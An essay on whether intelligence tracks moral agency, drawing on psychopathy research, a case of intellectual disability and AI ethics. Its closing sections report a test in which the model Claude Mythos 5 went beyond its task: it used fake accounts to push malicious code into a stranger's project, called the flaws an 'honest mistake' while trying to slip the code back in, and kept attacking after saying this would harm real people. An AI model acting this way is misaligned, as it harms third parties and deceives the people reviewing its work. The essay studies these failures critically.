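*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies totaling 4,376 participants. Psychopathy correlated at 0.10 with less mature moral reasoning, explaining about 1% of the variance. It correlated at 0.16 with approving of killing one person to save several in moral dilemmas. That answer is unusual, but some philosophers think it is correct, so it is weak evidence of moral ignorance.

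Tests of moral reasoning thus barely detect psychopathy, although their scores are closely linked to IQ. One study that Marshall and colleagues describe even found that psychopaths reasoned more maturely than other people. Some of the others tested students or members of the public, few of whom can have been highly psychopathic, so the average may understate the deficit in people who are. Some evidence also supports Blair. *The Association Between Callous–Unemotional Traits, Externalizing Problems, and Gender* cites research in which boys who showed little guilt or concern for others failed to distinguish moral from conventional wrongs.

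When psychopaths judge differently from other people, the difference often concerns what the victim feels. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) found that psychopathic prisoners were more lenient than other prisoners about people who hurt someone by accident. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* tested how people judged stories in which, for example, someone threw a rock and the victim was hurt, frightened, both or neither. Psychopathic traits had little relation to how people judged causing physical harm, but a stronger relation to how they judged causing fear.

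Psychopathic traits seem more closely related to what people say they would do than to what they call acceptable. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* reports that, among 102 students, those with more psychopathic traits, especially emotional coldness, were more willing to harm one person for the sake of several, but no more likely to call it acceptable. But *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study of American online workers who judged dilemmas either by their own standards or by society's. It suggested that people high in psychopathy differ from others both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's.

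These studies suggest that most psychopaths know which acts other people consider wrong and can roughly say why. They may miss some of what makes an act wrong for its victim, and their moral knowledge seems to influence their behavior less than other people's does.

### Whether indifference is an excuse

Suppose Ray, a psychopath with an IQ of 125, befriends a widow and talks her out of her savings. He knows that she will be miserable and that people call this theft, but he doesn't care.

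The philosophers Cordelia Fine and Jeanette Kennett argued in 2004 that people like Ray lack moral understanding and so should not be held criminally responsible. On their account, most children learn what is wrong with hitting because they feel bad when a playmate cries and are afraid of being punished. Someone who has never had these feelings could learn that hitting is forbidden without understanding why it is wrong. David Shoemaker argued in 2011 that psychopaths cannot recognize reasons based on what other people feel. He concluded that they are not morally responsible for ignoring those reasons, but may still be criminally responsible because they can understand that the law threatens them with prison.

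Finlay (2011), in *The Selves and the Shoemaker*, points out that this depends on what is missing. If Ray fails to share the widow's misery, he can still know that it is the reason people object to what he did. If being unmoved by that reason were an excuse, it would be too easy to escape blame. If he can't understand her misery, he may miss the reason, and that would excuse him. Finlay thinks the evidence favours poor understanding, since psychopaths do badly on some tests of recognising emotions. But poor understanding can't fully explain Ray's behaviour, because he has to understand a good deal about how a lonely woman feels to pick her out and wait for the right evening to ask her for money.

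Heidi Maibom, another philosopher, argued in 2008 that psychopaths are bad rather than mad. They know what they are doing, that it does harm, and that others think it wrong. People condemn them for their lack of concern for the victim, so that lack of concern can't also excuse them. This seems right about Ray. If indifference excused people, a man who felt some pity for the widow but robbed her anyway would be more to blame than Ray.

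Brink reaches a similar conclusion. He argues that a person has a fair chance to avoid wrongdoing only if he can recognise that an act is wrong and act on that knowledge. Empathy is one way to recognise wrongdoing, but there are others. A driver who can't tell red from green still has to stop at a red light, because he can see that the top lamp is lit. Similarly, Ray can learn that fraud ruins people without feeling sorry for them. It is harder to say whether he can act on what he knows. Psychopaths take large risks for trivial gains, which suggests poor control, but Brink notes that they often behave well with new acquaintances and when they know someone is watching. For now he doubts that psychopathy excuses anyone, but he leaves the question open to new evidence.

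Sinnott-Armstrong, who worked on the 2012 experiment, thinks it does. In *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* he describes a study that tried to measure how prisoners react instead of relying on what they say. Most people respond negatively to a word such as "murder" in under a second, too fast to fake. Prisoners high in psychopathy showed this response weakly or not at all, although they reacted normally to unpleasant things that had nothing to do with morality. He concludes that psychopaths can state moral rules but don't appreciate them. In his view, their crimes are therefore attributable to them, but they are not accountable, and courts should confine them securely without punishing them.

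The study is good evidence that moral words affect psychopaths differently from other people. It is less clear that people need a quick reaction to appreciate that something is wrong. A pathologist who has examined murder victims for thirty years may no longer react to the word "murder", yet she still appreciates what is wrong with it. She presumably did react once, and Ray may never have. But Maibom could accept all of the study's findings and interpret them as a measure of how little psychopaths care.

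Several writers hold psychopaths responsible in only one sense, but they disagree about which. Finlay sketches the reverse of Shoemaker's view, suggesting that it is unfair to punish people for something they could never have avoided, and that perhaps no psychopath could have gone through life without committing crimes. For Finlay, thinking badly of psychopaths' characters isn't unfair in the same way. Ramirez denies that psychopaths are morally responsible but thinks others can fittingly hate or despise them for the values their choices express.

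Levy would reduce the blame for another reason. He cites evidence that psychopaths have trouble imagining their own past and future, and argues that they therefore can't fully grasp what a person is. In his view, they can't intend the kind of harm that only a person can suffer, so when they hurt someone, they show no more ill will than if they had hurt an animal. But Ray sold the widow an investment for her old age. He must have understood that she had a future and cared about it, whether or not he could picture his own.

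Unlike the bear that steals campers' food, Ray knows that his victim will mind very much, so what he did reflects badly on him. He is therefore a moral agent on Maibom's view, and also on Sinnott-Armstrong's as far as attributability goes. On these views, premise 3 is false of him as it stands. A weaker claim is still true, which is that a very intelligent man can have little capacity to be moved by moral reasons.

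### Brain damage in infancy

Ray may have become indifferent for reasons unrelated to his intelligence. A few people with early brain injuries show more directly that intelligence and moral concern can develop separately. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults, aged 20 and 23, whose prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, had been damaged before they were 16 months old. A vehicle had run over one, and surgeons had removed a tumour from the other. According to the summary in *The role of medial prefrontal cortex in early social cognition*, their basic mental abilities were normal, but they stole, were violent, and did not change when others tried to correct them.

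The two patients also reasoned immaturely about moral dilemmas, mainly from their own point of view. People who suffer similar damage as adults share some of the other problems, such as ignoring the future consequences of their actions, but their social behaviour is much less severely affected. One explanation is that the damaged area helps children to acquire moral knowledge, which adults can keep if they have already acquired it. But immature reasoning can't fully explain the two patients' behaviour, since the British men with intellectual disabilities and no criminal record also reasoned immaturely about the law.

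Two patients can show that something is possible, but not how often it happens. They may also be unusual, because doctors are more likely to study a young woman with an old brain injury if she steals than if she works in a shop. Other cases show a similar pattern, though. *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* cites two further studies that found earlier damage leads to milder intellectual problems but worse social and moral reasoning. *Prefrontal damage in childhood and changes in the development of personality* traces such reports back to 1948 and adds a patient who was impulsive, disinhibited and bad at his job, but had a good verbal memory.

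The effects also vary. *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* describes B.W., a 14-year-old boy with a malformation in this part of the brain. He thought about moral dilemmas mostly in terms of what would happen to him. But on a written version of Turiel's task, he rated moral wrongs as worse than conventional ones and said that punching someone is wrong because it hurts. Asked about breaking a swing, he mentioned detention. He also scribbled and drew on the second sheet, so his mistakes may partly reflect his reluctance to take the test.

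### Kennett on autism

Kennett argued in 2002 that moral agency does not depend on empathy, even though psychopaths lack empathy and often treat people badly. Like many writers at the time, she believed that autistic people have little empathy. If empathy were essential, they should be as amoral as psychopaths, but many of them care a great deal about fairness and honesty, and are upset to learn that they have hurt someone. Kennett concluded that psychopaths are amoral because they lack a concern to find out what they have reason to do and to do it.

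Blair's task gives Kennett some support. In 1996 he gave it to autistic children, and even those who failed tests of understanding false beliefs could tell moral from conventional wrongs. Kennett also pointed out that psychopaths neglect their own futures as well as other people's welfare, as if they had trouble treating anything beyond the present moment as a reason. Finlay, however, attributes this neglect to a weak imagination. Vividly picturing how someone will feel in circumstances that aren't present helps people care about next year, or about a stranger. If he is right, psychopaths' recklessness doesn't show that the trouble lies in their reasoning.

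The more serious objection is that autistic people may not lack empathy. "Empathy" can mean working out what someone feels or being affected by it. Many autistic people find the first difficult, at least with people who aren't autistic, but are distressed once they realise that someone is suffering. Psychopaths tend to recognise what others feel without being affected by it. Damian Milton, an autistic sociologist, adds that misunderstanding goes in both directions, which he calls the "double empathy problem". Non-autistic people are also bad at reading autistic people, and there is some evidence that autistic people get on better with one another, so it makes little sense to say that only autistic people have a deficit.

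The philosopher Deborah Barnbaum relied on this mistake in *The Ethics of Autism* (2008), using autistic people's supposed lack of empathy to argue that they fall outside the moral community. Even the earlier finding that autistic children looked less at an adult who pretended to be hurt is weaker evidence of a lack of empathy than it seems, because a child who looks away may be indifferent or overwhelmed.

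If this criticism is right, Kennett's test doesn't work, because most autistic people aren't examples of conscience without empathy, though a few might be. Brink cites David Finch's memoir, *The Journal of Best Practices*, to illustrate how some people with Asperger's syndrome, now part of the autism diagnosis, learn from lists what others pick up without trying. But Finch wrote his lists to be a better husband, so he clearly cared how his wife felt, even if he may have been bad at reading her.

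### Judging Joan and Ray by the same theory

To show that intelligence and moral agency can each exist without the other, we need a single theory under which Joan is a moral agent and Ray is not. The table applies four theories to them and assumes that Joan gave up her scarf because Pat was sad.

| What the theory requires | Joan | Ray |
|---|---|---|
| The act expresses what the person cares about | Meets it | Meets it, to his discredit |
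| The person can recognise wrongdoing and act on that knowledge | Perhaps, for simple wrongs such as hitting | Probably meets it |
| The person is concerned to act on good reasons, as Kennett holds | Probably fails | Fails |
| The person can feel other people's distress, as Shoemaker held in 2009 | Probably meets it | Fails |

Only the last theory clearly separates Joan and Ray in the right way. Kennett's view supports premise 3 but makes premise 1 harder to defend, because a person who can't ask what she has reason to do may not be able to care about the answer. The first theory has the opposite effect, because it counts both Joan and Ray as moral agents.

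Shoemaker's 2009 theory looks more plausible once autism no longer counts against it, but it still implies that Ray isn't accountable to the widow, which Maibom would find absurd. Someone who agrees with Maibom can drop the claim that Ray isn't a moral agent and say only that he is intelligent but unmoved by other people's suffering, while Joan has little intelligence but is moved by it. The evidence about people like Ray is fairly strong and doesn't depend on any theory of responsibility. The evidence about people like Joan is weaker, because nobody has yet watched someone like her closely enough to rule out the other explanations for the scarf.

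## What would make a machine a moral agent

Ray understands other people well but is hardly moved by what happens to them. If Joan gave up her scarf for Pat's sake, another person's distress can move her even though she understands very little. So if being moved by moral reasons is what makes someone a moral agent, intelligence beyond a low minimum is neither necessary nor sufficient. A machine could then be a moral agent despite being bad at most things, and one that proves theorems may not be. Premise 4, that intelligence is a poor guide to moral agency in machines, needs more support than this.

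### Intelligence as evidence

Despite people like Joan and Ray, intelligence could be evidence of moral agency in the same way that a fever is evidence of flu. A fever is neither necessary nor sufficient for flu, but if 80% of patients with flu had a fever and only 10% of other patients did, finding one would multiply the odds of flu by eight.

Nobody can work out the corresponding figures for machines, because there are no machines that everyone agrees are moral agents. The figures for people may not apply to machines, just as a temperature of 38.5°C is a fever in a person but normal for a cat.

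*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) treats capabilities as evidence in this way, but for consciousness rather than moral agency. In the model, the evidence strongly supports consciousness in chickens and very strongly supports it in humans. Chickens can't pass the exams that language models pass, so the evidence for their consciousness must include more than that sort of intelligence.

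In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) gives two reasons to think that intelligence tells us little about moral agency. Psychopaths can be as intelligent as anyone else. And according to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", nearly any level of intelligence could be combined with nearly any final goal. But the thesis is only about which combinations are possible. Training a system on millions of human conversations might still produce good aims more often than bad ones.

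Intelligence is probably good evidence of some of the abilities a moral agent uses, such as working out whether people will get hurt. It is much weaker evidence that the agent cares if they do. Whether intelligence is a poor guide to moral agency therefore depends on what such agency requires, and philosophers writing about machines disagree about that.

### Judging machines by what they do

*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) gives the most inclusive criterion. It defines an agent as something interactive (it responds to events), autonomous (it can also change without a prompt) and adaptive (it can change the rules it follows). Under this criterion, an agent is a moral agent if its actions can do good or evil. It doesn't need free will, feelings or a mind, so animals and organisations can qualify too.

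A program that sends out ambulances might answer calls, move idle ambulances without waiting for a call, and change its own rules as it learns where accidents happen. If we decide that an ambulance must arrive within 15 minutes, then on Floridi and Sanders's definition the program is morally good if all its actions respect that threshold and evil if any of them violates it. By the same rule, a threshold that forbids hitting makes Joan evil because of one slap. It also makes most people with a brother evil, since most of them have hit him at least once.

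Floridi and Sanders's definition is useful for deciding which system to repair or switch off. But a late ambulance doesn't reflect badly on the program the way the slap reflects badly on Joan. Véliz points out that hurricanes also cause harm without anyone directing them. Floridi and Sanders can answer that a hurricane doesn't learn, but a program can learn to reduce delays without regretting them.

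*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* objects that the answer depends on who is looking. A user may not notice that a program follows a table of rules it cannot modify, but its designer will. On this view, such a program is not a moral agent, and its designer is fully responsible for what it does. Current AI agents are hard to classify by this test. The numbers they learned in training usually stay fixed while they work, but many can write themselves notes that change how they act later.

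In *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, Gogoshin (2021) argues that our practice of holding one another responsible requires only the capacity to behave reliably according to moral norms. Suppose a man promises to help a friend move house but stays at a bar to watch a match instead. His friend's resentment hurts him, and next time he turns up. He may have learned that promises matter, or he may only want to avoid being hurt again, and his friend usually can't tell which. People acquire the capacity for reliable moral behavior because they are sensitive to praise and blame, while a robot could be designed to have it. On this view, a robot that reliably followed moral norms would be morally responsible. Gogoshin argues that if we demanded more, we would probably have to exclude many people we now count as members of the moral community.

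That is a good reason not to set a very high standard, but it doesn't show that we can't discover motives. The friend could notice over the years whether the man keeps promises that nobody would catch him breaking. Staff could find out in much the same way whether Joan gives up her scarf out of kindness or to stop a noise, though for Gogoshin her motive would make no difference.

Himma, in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, objects that praise and punishment make sense only for beings that can feel emotions such as pride and shame. Gogoshin concedes that blaming a robot could leave a "blame vacuum", since it can't feel guilty and nobody can forgive it. Gogoshin proposes institutions that compensate victims and stand in for wrongdoers who can't make amends, and would offer the same help to people who can't answer for themselves. This may well be good for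 the victims, but it is hard to see what calling the robot responsible adds if an insurer pays, an engineer apologises and the robot feels nothing.

Véliz thinks holding algorithms responsible would do harm, because the people who build and use them could escape blame by shifting it to the algorithms. This is a reason for courts to be careful, but it can't show whether a machine is a moral agent. The legal and moral questions can also have different answers. In *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, Fourie (2026) argues that a machine's actions could have legal consequences of their own without the machine being a moral agent, much as a company can sign a contract.

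### Whether a moral agent has to feel

In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. Véliz asks whether a zombie could be a moral agent. Suppose a zombie steps on a woman's foot and moves away when she says it hurts. Since the zombie has never felt pain, Véliz doubts that the woman's pain was its reason for moving. For Véliz, a reason is something that matters to the one who acts, and nothing matters to a being that can't feel. Véliz argues that algorithms can't feel either, so what we call their values are only "items on a list".

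Véliz also doubts that a list of rules could replace moral understanding. A programmer might tell a robot not to make people cry, as a stand-in for not making them suffer. The robot would then refuse to vaccinate children. The programmer could add an exception for vaccines, but the robot would eventually encounter a case that nobody had thought of.

Véliz's 2021 claim that an algorithm can't be persuaded with good reasons, only programmed, looks weaker now. If a user tells a present-day coding agent that a folder holds the only copy of a colleague's thesis, the agent may well decide not to delete it, though nobody wrote a rule about theses. Véliz could still say that the user's sentence works as one more instruction, and the agent's behavior alone can't settle whether that is right.

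Semler accepts that machines may feel nothing but denies that this matters for moral agency. A being without feelings could know that pain exists, that people want it to stop, and how it affects their behavior. Someone who has never been a refugee can understand why it matters that another person is one. Nobody knows what suffering is like for an octopus, yet we can understand why hurting one is wrong.

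Véliz answers that all these people have at least felt something and can extrapolate from it. Semler objects that someone who has only been sad in ordinary ways can't claim on that basis to know what depression is like, so something else must help them understand a depressed friend. Still, Semler admits that no being has yet had moral understanding without consciousness.

Semler's case is stronger on knowledge than on motivation. Ray knows what the widow will feel and takes her money anyway, so knowing about pain isn't enough to make someone act on it. Semler replies that a machine could want others to be well, because wanting doesn't require feeling. This is plausible if a desire is any state that steers a being towards a result, but if wanting something requires minding whether one gets it, Véliz is right. Ray can also feel, so feeling isn't enough either. Véliz agrees, since she claims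 only that moral agents must feel. She cites evidence that psychopaths who tolerate more pain tend to be more callous.

Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, argues that consciousness can't be a condition of moral agency because people competently judge who is a moral agent without knowing who is conscious. Since people may simply take one another's consciousness for granted, Gudmunsen limits the argument to non-humans, whose consciousness is often unclear. But people have little practice in judging whether non-humans are moral agents, so there is little competence to appeal to.

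Behavioural tests may not show whether machines feel. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), whether such systems are conscious remains an open question, and a system could in principle work out what others think without feeling anything. If Semler is right, such a machine could do wrong even though it could not be wronged, the opposite of an infant's position. Floridi and Sanders called such an agent "utterly unrealistic", but Formosa and colleagues think AI might produce one.

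### Whether current systems act for reasons of their own

Formosa and colleagues compare three toasters. The first burns people who touch it. The second has a warning light because its designer wanted to prevent burns. The third, which is imaginary, turns on its light because it has concluded that it ought to warn people. Only the third resembles a moral agent, and to be one, it would also have to handle many kinds of new situations beyond making toast.

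They think current AI falls well short. An autonomous agent has values of its own and can examine and change them. They argue that AI systems get their values from training and can't revise them, which makes the systems resemble people who grew up under severe oppression. They also wrote in 2025 that language models can't learn from events as they happen. This fits newer AI agents less well, since a coding agent that gets an error message will usually try something else, though that is different from asking whether the task is worth doing.

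In the doctoral thesis *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) argues that existing systems don't act intentionally because they have no beliefs or desires. Gudmunsen disagrees, arguing that any state that guides behaviour in the right way is a belief or desire, and that many artificial agents already seem to have such states. Gudmunsen excludes these agents from moral agency because they depend on moral deference, taking moral answers from someone else. A man who phoned his priest before every decision might always do the right thing, but the judgement would be the priest's. Children also start out by deferring, so what matters is whether they can later disagree with the people who taught them.

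Chance doesn't supply this independence. A language model calculates how likely each possible next piece of text is, and the program then usually draws one at random. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) argues that this is only a random draw, and that the model doesn't stand behind what it produces. Keshet is right that a random draw is not a choice, but the argument that models can't choose because probabilities fully describe how they work is less convincing. If scientists one day described Joan's brain as completely, she would still have chosen to give Pat the scarf.

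The point about standing behind one's words is stronger. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models can answer from several incompatible moral outlooks instead of one stable standpoint. If a model defends bullfighting to one user and condemns it to the next, it is unclear which view anyone could hold the model to.

### The same criteria for Joan and an AI agent

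The table applies the main criteria to Joan, a nonspeaking woman with a severe intellectual disability, and to a current AI agent that carries out long tasks on a computer. The entries for Joan rest on the assumption that she gave up her scarf because Pat was sad.

| What the criterion requires | Joan | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Floridi and Sanders: responds, acts unprompted, adapts, and can do good or harm | Meets it | Probably meets it from a user's view; less clearly from a designer's |
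| Gogoshin: can reliably follow moral norms | Probably meets it for the norms of her home | Uncertain, since such agents sometimes break rules |
| Véliz: can feel, and so understand what hurting someone means | Can feel; probably understands simple hurts | Fails, unless it has feelings nobody has established |
| Semler: has moral concepts, responds to moral reasons and understands them | Probably fails if understanding requires explanation | Fails, according to Semler, but a future system could pass |
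| Formosa and colleagues, on full moral agency: acts on its own aims and can deliberate about right and wrong | Has her own aims; probably fails on deliberation | Fails on both, according to them |

Only Véliz's criterion fairly clearly includes Joan and excludes the AI agent. People can feel pain without reasoning well, and a machine's ability to reason well doesn't show that it feels pain. Semler and Formosa and colleagues would probably exclude both, Joan because she can't argue about the wants she has, and the AI agent because they doubt that it wants anything, even though it can produce arguments.

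Semler's criterion could eventually favour a machine over Joan. Semler explains moral understanding using a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills, which includes following someone's explanation of why an act is wrong, giving the explanation in one's own words, and reaching the right conclusion about a similar case. Joan can't put anything into words, whereas a language model can do so at length. The philosopher Paulina Sliwa objects that people can understand that something is wrong without being able to say why. Semler accepts that there may be several ways to understand morality, and uses this to allow that machines could do so by reasoning without feeling. Semler should then allow the same possibility for Joan, who may feel what is wrong with hitting without being able to reason about it.

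Whether premise 4 is true therefore depends partly on the criterion for moral agency. If moral agency requires Hills's abilities, a machine's intelligence is fairly good evidence that it has much of what it needs, and premise 4 is doubtful. If it requires caring about others, intelligence is much weaker evidence. Joan's case can't settle the choice by itself, because someone who prefers Hills's list can deny that she is a moral agent. Huckleberry Finn's case is a better argument against requiring explanation, because he can explain himself but his explanations all support the wrong choice.

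Semler's thesis offers a middle position, in which a being can act wrongly without being responsible for its acts. Joan's slap might be wrong in this sense even if she doesn't deserve blame. Semler thinks existing AI systems don't meet even this lower standard.

### Why evidence about Joan doesn't transfer to machines

Suppose an AI agent stopped work on its own task to help another user who was upset. This would resemble Joan's gift of the scarf, but it would be weaker evidence of kindness, because we would lack much of what supports seeing Joan's gift as kind.

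Giving up the scarf was hard for Joan. She screamed when a nurse put it in the wash, so she needed a strong motive to part with it for a night. If an AI agent feels nothing, giving up its task isn't hard for it, and the sacrifice can't show how much it cares. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) finds no sign that basic language models feel good or bad while they run. If later evidence showed that some AI systems do, their sacrifices would be better evidence of how much they care.

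Joan also has a body that gets hungry, tired and ill. She has needed comfort herself, which helps her recognise that Pat needs it. Formosa and colleagues think that even a bacterium has needs that a computer program lacks, because it has to keep itself alive. A program may protect itself from being switched off, but perhaps only because it couldn't then finish its task. Still, bodily need is not obviously necessary for caring about others, since a person who felt no hunger could still feed someone who did.

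Upbringing makes a larger difference to the evidence. Joan grew up among people who comforted her when she cried and scolded her when she hit someone. Most children learn to care about others in roughly this way, so when Joan does what a kind person would do, it is reasonable to suspect that she does it because she cares. A language model learns from an enormous amount of text in which people comfort one another, and developers then reward it for answers that people like. It would probably produce comforting words whether or not it cared. *When Should We Protect AI?* describes this problem in Replika, an AI companion app. Its makers designed it to seem emotionally authentic, so its apparent emotions are weak evidence of real ones.

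The people who know Joan remember how she has treated them over many years. Her sister can say whether she usually notices when others are sad, and whether she was kinder to Pat than to the night nurse. A basic language model keeps no memory from one conversation to the next. Replika stores old exchanges, but it retrieves them and adds them to the new one instead of building them into a coherent picture of itself. A company may also replace the model behind a familiar name, so a user who has talked to one companion for three years may have talked to several models.

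The machine is in one respect easier to study than Joan, because its developer can record every word it writes and put it in the same situation a thousand times with one detail changed. If it helped silent users as readily as those who complained, and kept helping when this lowered its score, praise-seeking would be a less likely explanation for its help. Researchers could learn a good deal this way about what motivates a machine, even if they couldn't tell whether it feels anything.

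### The objection to using disabled people as test cases

Putting a disabled woman and a computer program in the same table may offend people, with some reason. Philosophers arguing for animals' rights have often compared people with severe cognitive disabilities to animals. They ask why we treat a pig so much worse than a human being if the two have similar mental abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Licia Carlson and Eva Kittay, among others, find these comparisons unnecessary and offensive.

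Carlson (2021), in *Why Does Intellectual Disability Matter to Philosophy?*, calls such uses of disabled people "conceptual exploitation". Philosophers use "the severely cognitively disabled" to mark the limit of personhood without looking at how any of these people live, so the person in the argument need not resemble anyone real. Crary adds that people in many parts of Europe and the English-speaking world have used comparisons with animals to urge the subordination and abuse of disabled people. Brison (2021) says in *Valuing the Lives of People with Profound Intellectual Disabilities* that the comparisons don't even raise the standing of animals.

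The argument about machines starts from Joan's ability to be kind. The writers Carlson criticises start instead from what a disabled person supposedly lacks, and ask what others owe that person. Joan is an example of a moral agent, and anyone whose theory leaves her out has to explain why. Nobody is proposing to treat her like a chatbot, and what others owe her doesn't depend on whether she is a moral agent.

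This answers the worry about Joan's standing, but only part of the objection. Joan is useful to the argument because her intelligence is very low, so she is still singled out for what she lacks. Some of the criteria exclude her, and a careless reader could take that as a judgment about real people. Carlson also warns about invented cases like Joan's, and it is easy to make up a woman who has exactly the abilities an argument needs.

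Writers can reduce these risks by checking invented examples against real lives and changing any that don't fit. Carlson recommends stories and films that show disabled people's lives in detail, and humility about what one doesn't know. Kittay's book about Sesha is a good model. *Learning from my daughter*, Ethics of Care's review of the book, describes Sesha, then nearly 50, as a new source of knowledge for philosophers. Labels matter too. In *Notes to Cognitive Disability and Moral Status*, which accompanies their encyclopedia entry, David Wasserman and colleagues explain that they avoid Jeff McMahan's label "radical cognitive limitation" because his definition includes a comparison with animals that they want to assess.

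People with milder intellectual disabilities can say what they think of arguments like this one, and researchers should ask them before publishing. Those who can't speak can still show that they don't want to take part. If a real woman like Joan turned away whenever an observer came into the room, the observer should leave, even if that meant never finding out why she gave away her scarf. Researchers also shouldn't make her housemate cry to see what she would do.

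## What AI systems say about right and wrong, and what they do

Researchers shouldn't make Pat cry to find out what Joan would do, but they can put an AI system in the same situation hundreds of times. In 2026 they did this with a language model that had attacked a stranger's software project. Once the model had the facts, it usually said that such an attack would harm a real person, but it kept attacking.

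### Moral judgement on paper

Language models give moral advice that many people rate as highly as an expert's. In 2025 Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, with The Ethicist, a New York Times advice column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Americans who read the answers rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. But the ratings only measure how good the advice seemed, and readers may have rewarded a clear and friendly style.

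MoReBench, a test that Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues published later that year, scores a model's reasoning instead of its verdict. It has 1,000 scenarios, and experts wrote more than 23,000 criteria for what good reasoning about them should include or avoid. Models' results in mathematics, programming and science did not predict their scores on MoReBench. In Langdon's studies of British men, however, IQ strongly predicted how well the men explained moral reasons. Explaining right and wrong may therefore depend less on general ability in machines than in people, though the models may have been too similar in ability for a link to show.

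Another study from 2025, by Vanessa Cheung and colleagues, found that most of the models leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could depend on the wording of the question. Such a model might answer "no" when a man asks whether he should report his colleague, and "no" again when he asks whether he should keep quiet. Developers have since replaced the models in all three studies, and newer ones may be more consistent.

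Critics have a more basic objection to such tests. Models learn from text that includes a vast number of advice columns, philosophy essays and arguments about who was in the wrong, so a good answer may show only that a model has learned to predict what a thoughtful person would write next. Julia Haas and colleagues called this the "facsimile problem" in *Nature* in 2026.

Testers can partly rule out copying from the training text by inventing dilemmas unlike anything in it. But a model could reason well about a new dilemma without that reasoning affecting what it does, just as an ethics professor can write an original paper on honesty and still falsify her expenses. To find out whether moral reasoning guides a model's actions, researchers have to give it tasks and observe how it acts.

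### An attack on a stranger

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, measured how well several models could hack by asking them to get a protected piece of data out of a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the usual safeguards against hacking. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the company's model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in nine of its 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

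In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried permitted methods first and failed. It then tried to get harmful code into a project run by a developer who had nothing to do with the test, using fake accounts to press the developer to accept it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that when a reviewer noticed problems with the code, the model called them an "honest mistake", pretended to correct them, and tried to add the harmful part again. The developer never accepted the code, and AISI found no real harm. Joan can't apologise for hitting Pat, but if she stopped hitting people, that would be worth more than the model's apology.

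Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI did not know at first when the model had understood that its actions were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident. During a long task, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the developer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. In some runs, Mythos 5 then continued its task while another program made up the responses, so that nothing reached the internet. In others, the researchers asked it directly about the developer and what the test allowed.

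After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that attacking would be harmful and out of scope, but its conduct did not change. With all 16 additions, it continued in all 25 runs, counting runs in which it only prepared an attack. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs.

An order not to attack stopped the model in most runs, so it was able to stop. The facts that would justify such an order had no visible effect. If Joan lets Pat keep the chair because Pat's leg is in plaster, however, she acts on a fact, without anyone having to give her a rule.

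Mythos 5 was the most extreme case, but five of the six other models in the main comparison also often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, didn't attack at all. The finding depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, just three models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear gap between their answers and their conduct.

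When Anthropic separately replayed the incident from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic considered the incident about as serious as an earlier one involving the same model, but somewhat less of a departure from the task because Mythos 5 had tried permitted methods first. Anthropic also said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, according to *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* in The Indian Express. But the company added that the underlying failures are not necessarily specific to hacking, and that they point to wider problems with how the model behaves in tests.

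Mythos 5 can thus explain why an act is wrong and do it anyway, while Joan seems to treat Pat kindly without being able to explain anything. The evidence about Mythos 5 is stronger, because it comes from hundreds of runs under controlled conditions, and nobody has watched a real person like Joan nearly as closely. The Mythos 5 evidence alone is enough to show that fluent moral explanation is a poor substitute for a record of conduct.

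### Why its answers and its conduct came apart

Mythos 5 may have believed that nobody real was involved. It called the people it targeted "personas", and in the replays that belief would have been correct, because the developer's responses were made up. Such a mistake can be reasonable. Anthropic reports four earlier incidents in which the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

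But Mythos 5's reasons for thinking so were bad. It often took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the developer was an AI program, although many human programmers keep such a file. Sometimes it argued that dates in 2026 showed the whole environment was fake, when the year really was 2026. It also argued that the test must have a solution, so the developer must be part of the test. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which led to the conclusion that the developer was simulated. If the model had only been careless, some of its mistakes should have led to the opposite conclusion.

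Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". A man who finds a wallet does something similar when he persuades himself that the owner must be rich. He may sincerely believe it, but it is a poor excuse because his wish to keep the money led him to believe it.

Another possibility is that the model didn't connect the two situations. Developers train models to answer questions about right and wrong, and they also reward models for finishing long tasks. What a model learns from answering the questions may not carry over to the tasks. Models' written reasoning gives this some support. In the runs where a model attacked, it mentioned possible harm in its reasoning only 11% to 57% of the time, depending on the model. XenoSpectrum reports that attacks were less common when the model mentioned the harm early, although models almost never stopped once they had begun.

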